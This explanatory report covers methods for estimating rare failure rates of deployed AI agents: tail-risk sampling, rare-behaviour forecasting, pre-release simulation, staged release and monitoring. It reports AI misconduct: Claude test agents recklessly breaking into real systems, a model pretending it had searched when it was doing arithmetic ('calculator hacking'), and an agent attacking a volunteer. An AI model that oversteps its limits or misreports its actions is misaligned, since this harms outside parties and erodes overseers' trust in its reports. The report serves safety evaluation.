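The estimate depends on how finely people divide the failures. In the taxonomy by Wang and colleagues, the rarest mode has 38 incidents, so no mode has just one and the estimate is zero. But the modes are very broad. "Boundary violation" covers both an agent that bought eggs when its user had asked only for prices and an agent that published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. With narrower categories, many incidents would be the only one in their category.

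At a sensible level of detail, failures in the same category have the same remedy. The airline could put all lost wheelchair requests in one category if a single check would catch them, but it would need another category for agents that confuse two passengers with the same name. With these categories, an estimate of 3% means about 3% of the next failures will need a remedy the airline hasn't thought of.

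### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but this limit is often too high to be useful. Researchers have tried to estimate the rate of rare failures more precisely by measuring how close a model comes to failing on each request.

A model's output varies, so it may handle a request safely in one test and still fail once in 10,000 attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with a fraudulent email. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when the randomness in its output was switched off. When the researchers switched it back on and repeated each request 10,000 times, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

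Repeating every request so often is expensive, so they used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then corrected for the change by giving each answer a weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

To estimate how often the original model would fail, the method averages the weights of all the answers, counting harmless ones as zero. With 500 samples, it could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an airline that rents a model from a supplier couldn't use it.

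Another method extrapolates from a small set of requests to a much larger one. In Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, the quantity of interest is p(n), the failure probability of the riskiest request to be expected among n requests. The researchers found that it tends to follow the pattern

−ln p(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest requests in the test. Each tenfold increase in requests therefore shrinks −ln p(n) by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is two thirds:

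| Requests | Failure probability of the riskiest request | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no failure and might conclude that the model was safe. According to the forecast, a larger deployment will include much riskier requests.

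Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to decide whether a risk deserves attention, but not how many staff to hire to deal with it. Across a wider range of tests, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

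Both papers studied single answers, so neither shows that the methods would work for an agent's long tasks.

### Forecasting failure rates before a release

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid unrealistic test requests by using real ones. They took users' conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies. Because the conversations are real, this is also much harder for models to recognise as a test than an ordinary evaluation.

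For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at what happened after release. They also made forecasts for earlier models retrospectively. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. For the kinds that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation was right in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for those prompts.

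Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. At 10,000 replies a day, the forecast amounts to one case about every six days, and the true rate to more than three a day.

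Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, not from changes in what users asked. Agents are especially prone to this problem because their tools depend on files and services that change. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the forecast is meant to prevent. For coding agents at OpenAI, the researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools, using the original records and a copy of the code. A judging model then mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

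A simulation can also miss rare failures because its sample is too small. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.

### When use changes

The rule of three, the Good-Turing estimate and the forecasts all assume that future tasks will resemble past ones. Suppose 99% of the airline's requests are simple and the agent fails on 0.1% of them. The other 1% are group bookings, and it fails on 20% of those. Overall, the agent fails on about 0.3% of tasks and has a 41% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. If it passed, the airline would conclude that the failure rate was at most 1%, which would be true for the usual mix of requests.

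Then a storm closes an airport, and 40% of the day's requests come from groups. The failure rate rises to about 8%, or 800 failures in 10,000 tasks, although the agent has not changed. The other methods fail for the same reason. Failures from ordinary weeks provide little evidence of mistakes that occur only when an agent splits up a group, so the Good-Turing estimate is too low, and a forecast based on ordinary requests leaves out the riskiest ones.

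The way people use an agent can also change without an event like a storm. Customers find out which phrases get them refunds, and staff who trust the agent give it harder work. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In OpenAI's data, the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during the life of one model than between one model and the next, although some of this variation came from OpenAI's changes to the instructions.

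An airline can partly protect itself by estimating the failure rate separately for each type of request and recalculating the overall rate as the mix changes. If the airline had tested group bookings separately, it would have known about the 20% failure rate before the storm. This works only for types of request that somebody has thought to test.

### Test agents that acted on real systems

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet without the test designers realizing it. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no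 attempt at concealment.

No number of clean runs in a properly isolated test would have revealed this problem, because the same actions do no harm there. The failure required both a human mistake and a model that didn't act on signs of it. Pan and colleagues discuss incidents of this kind at several organisations and place them at four levels at once: a technical component, the agent's checks on when to stop, its conduct, and the governance of the test.

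Anthropic disclosed the incidents after Wang and colleagues had collected their data. The incidents would probably fit the mode "boundary violation", since the agents reached further than anyone had intended. So an incident can surprise everyone involved and still fit an existing mode. A company can use a complete list of broad modes to consider where its agent might overstep, but it can't learn from the list that a test network is open.

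### Releasing an agent in stages

A company can look for failures that appear only in real use before they affect many people. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends gathering evidence from shadow and canary runs before giving a system more authority over live work. In a shadow run, the agent proposes actions on real requests but carries out none of them, while in a canary run it acts on a small share of those requests.

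The same work warns against relying only on replays of past requests. Replays omit any request that someone rejected before it was recorded, and people may submit different tasks once they know a different system will handle them. Shadow runs use current requests, but customers never respond to what the agent would have done, so these runs can't reveal misunderstandings that build up over a conversation.

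Suppose the airline gives its agent a random 1% of requests, or 100 a day, for 30 days. If a particular serious failure occurs in 0.1% of tasks, it will affect about three customers, compared with about 300 in a full release. If no serious failure occurs in the 3,000 tasks, the rule of three gives a highest plausible rate of 0.1%, or ten a day at full scale. The airline can then decide whether ten a day is acceptable before giving the agent more requests.

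This calculation holds only if the requests are a random sample. Companies often start with easy requests, which is sensible for safety but provides no evidence about harder ones. A month without a storm is also weak evidence of how the agent will handle one. Some failures depend on scale, as when thousands of passengers ask for the last seats on the same flight and the agent handles all their requests at once.

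### What monitoring can add

After a release, Williams and colleagues repeat the simulation's measurements on real use. They check whether any kind of misbehaviour was missing from their list, whether each known kind became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were. This is how they found the 21-fold error. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the failure probability of the riskiest request seen so far, as a warning that can rise before anything goes wrong.

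Complaints alone are a poor way to monitor an agent because they reveal only the errors customers notice. A random audit can estimate the total. If an airline checks 1,000 of 10,000 completed tasks and finds 12 errors, there are probably about 120 in all. If customers have reported 45 of them, about 75 remain unreported.

The airline should also record the details that Wang and colleagues list as missing from public databases: the agent's level of autonomy, how many actions it had taken since a person was last involved, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the result, and who was harmed. If the airline also records how many tasks of each type the agent attempted, it can calculate failure rates, which the 695 public incidents cannot provide.

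Monitoring helps only if somebody can act on it in time. An alert about a rising number of improper refunds lets the airline suspend refunds while the agent continues with date changes. An alert comes too late for an action that takes nine seconds and destroys the backups needed to undo it, so the airline has to prevent such an action through the agent's permissions.
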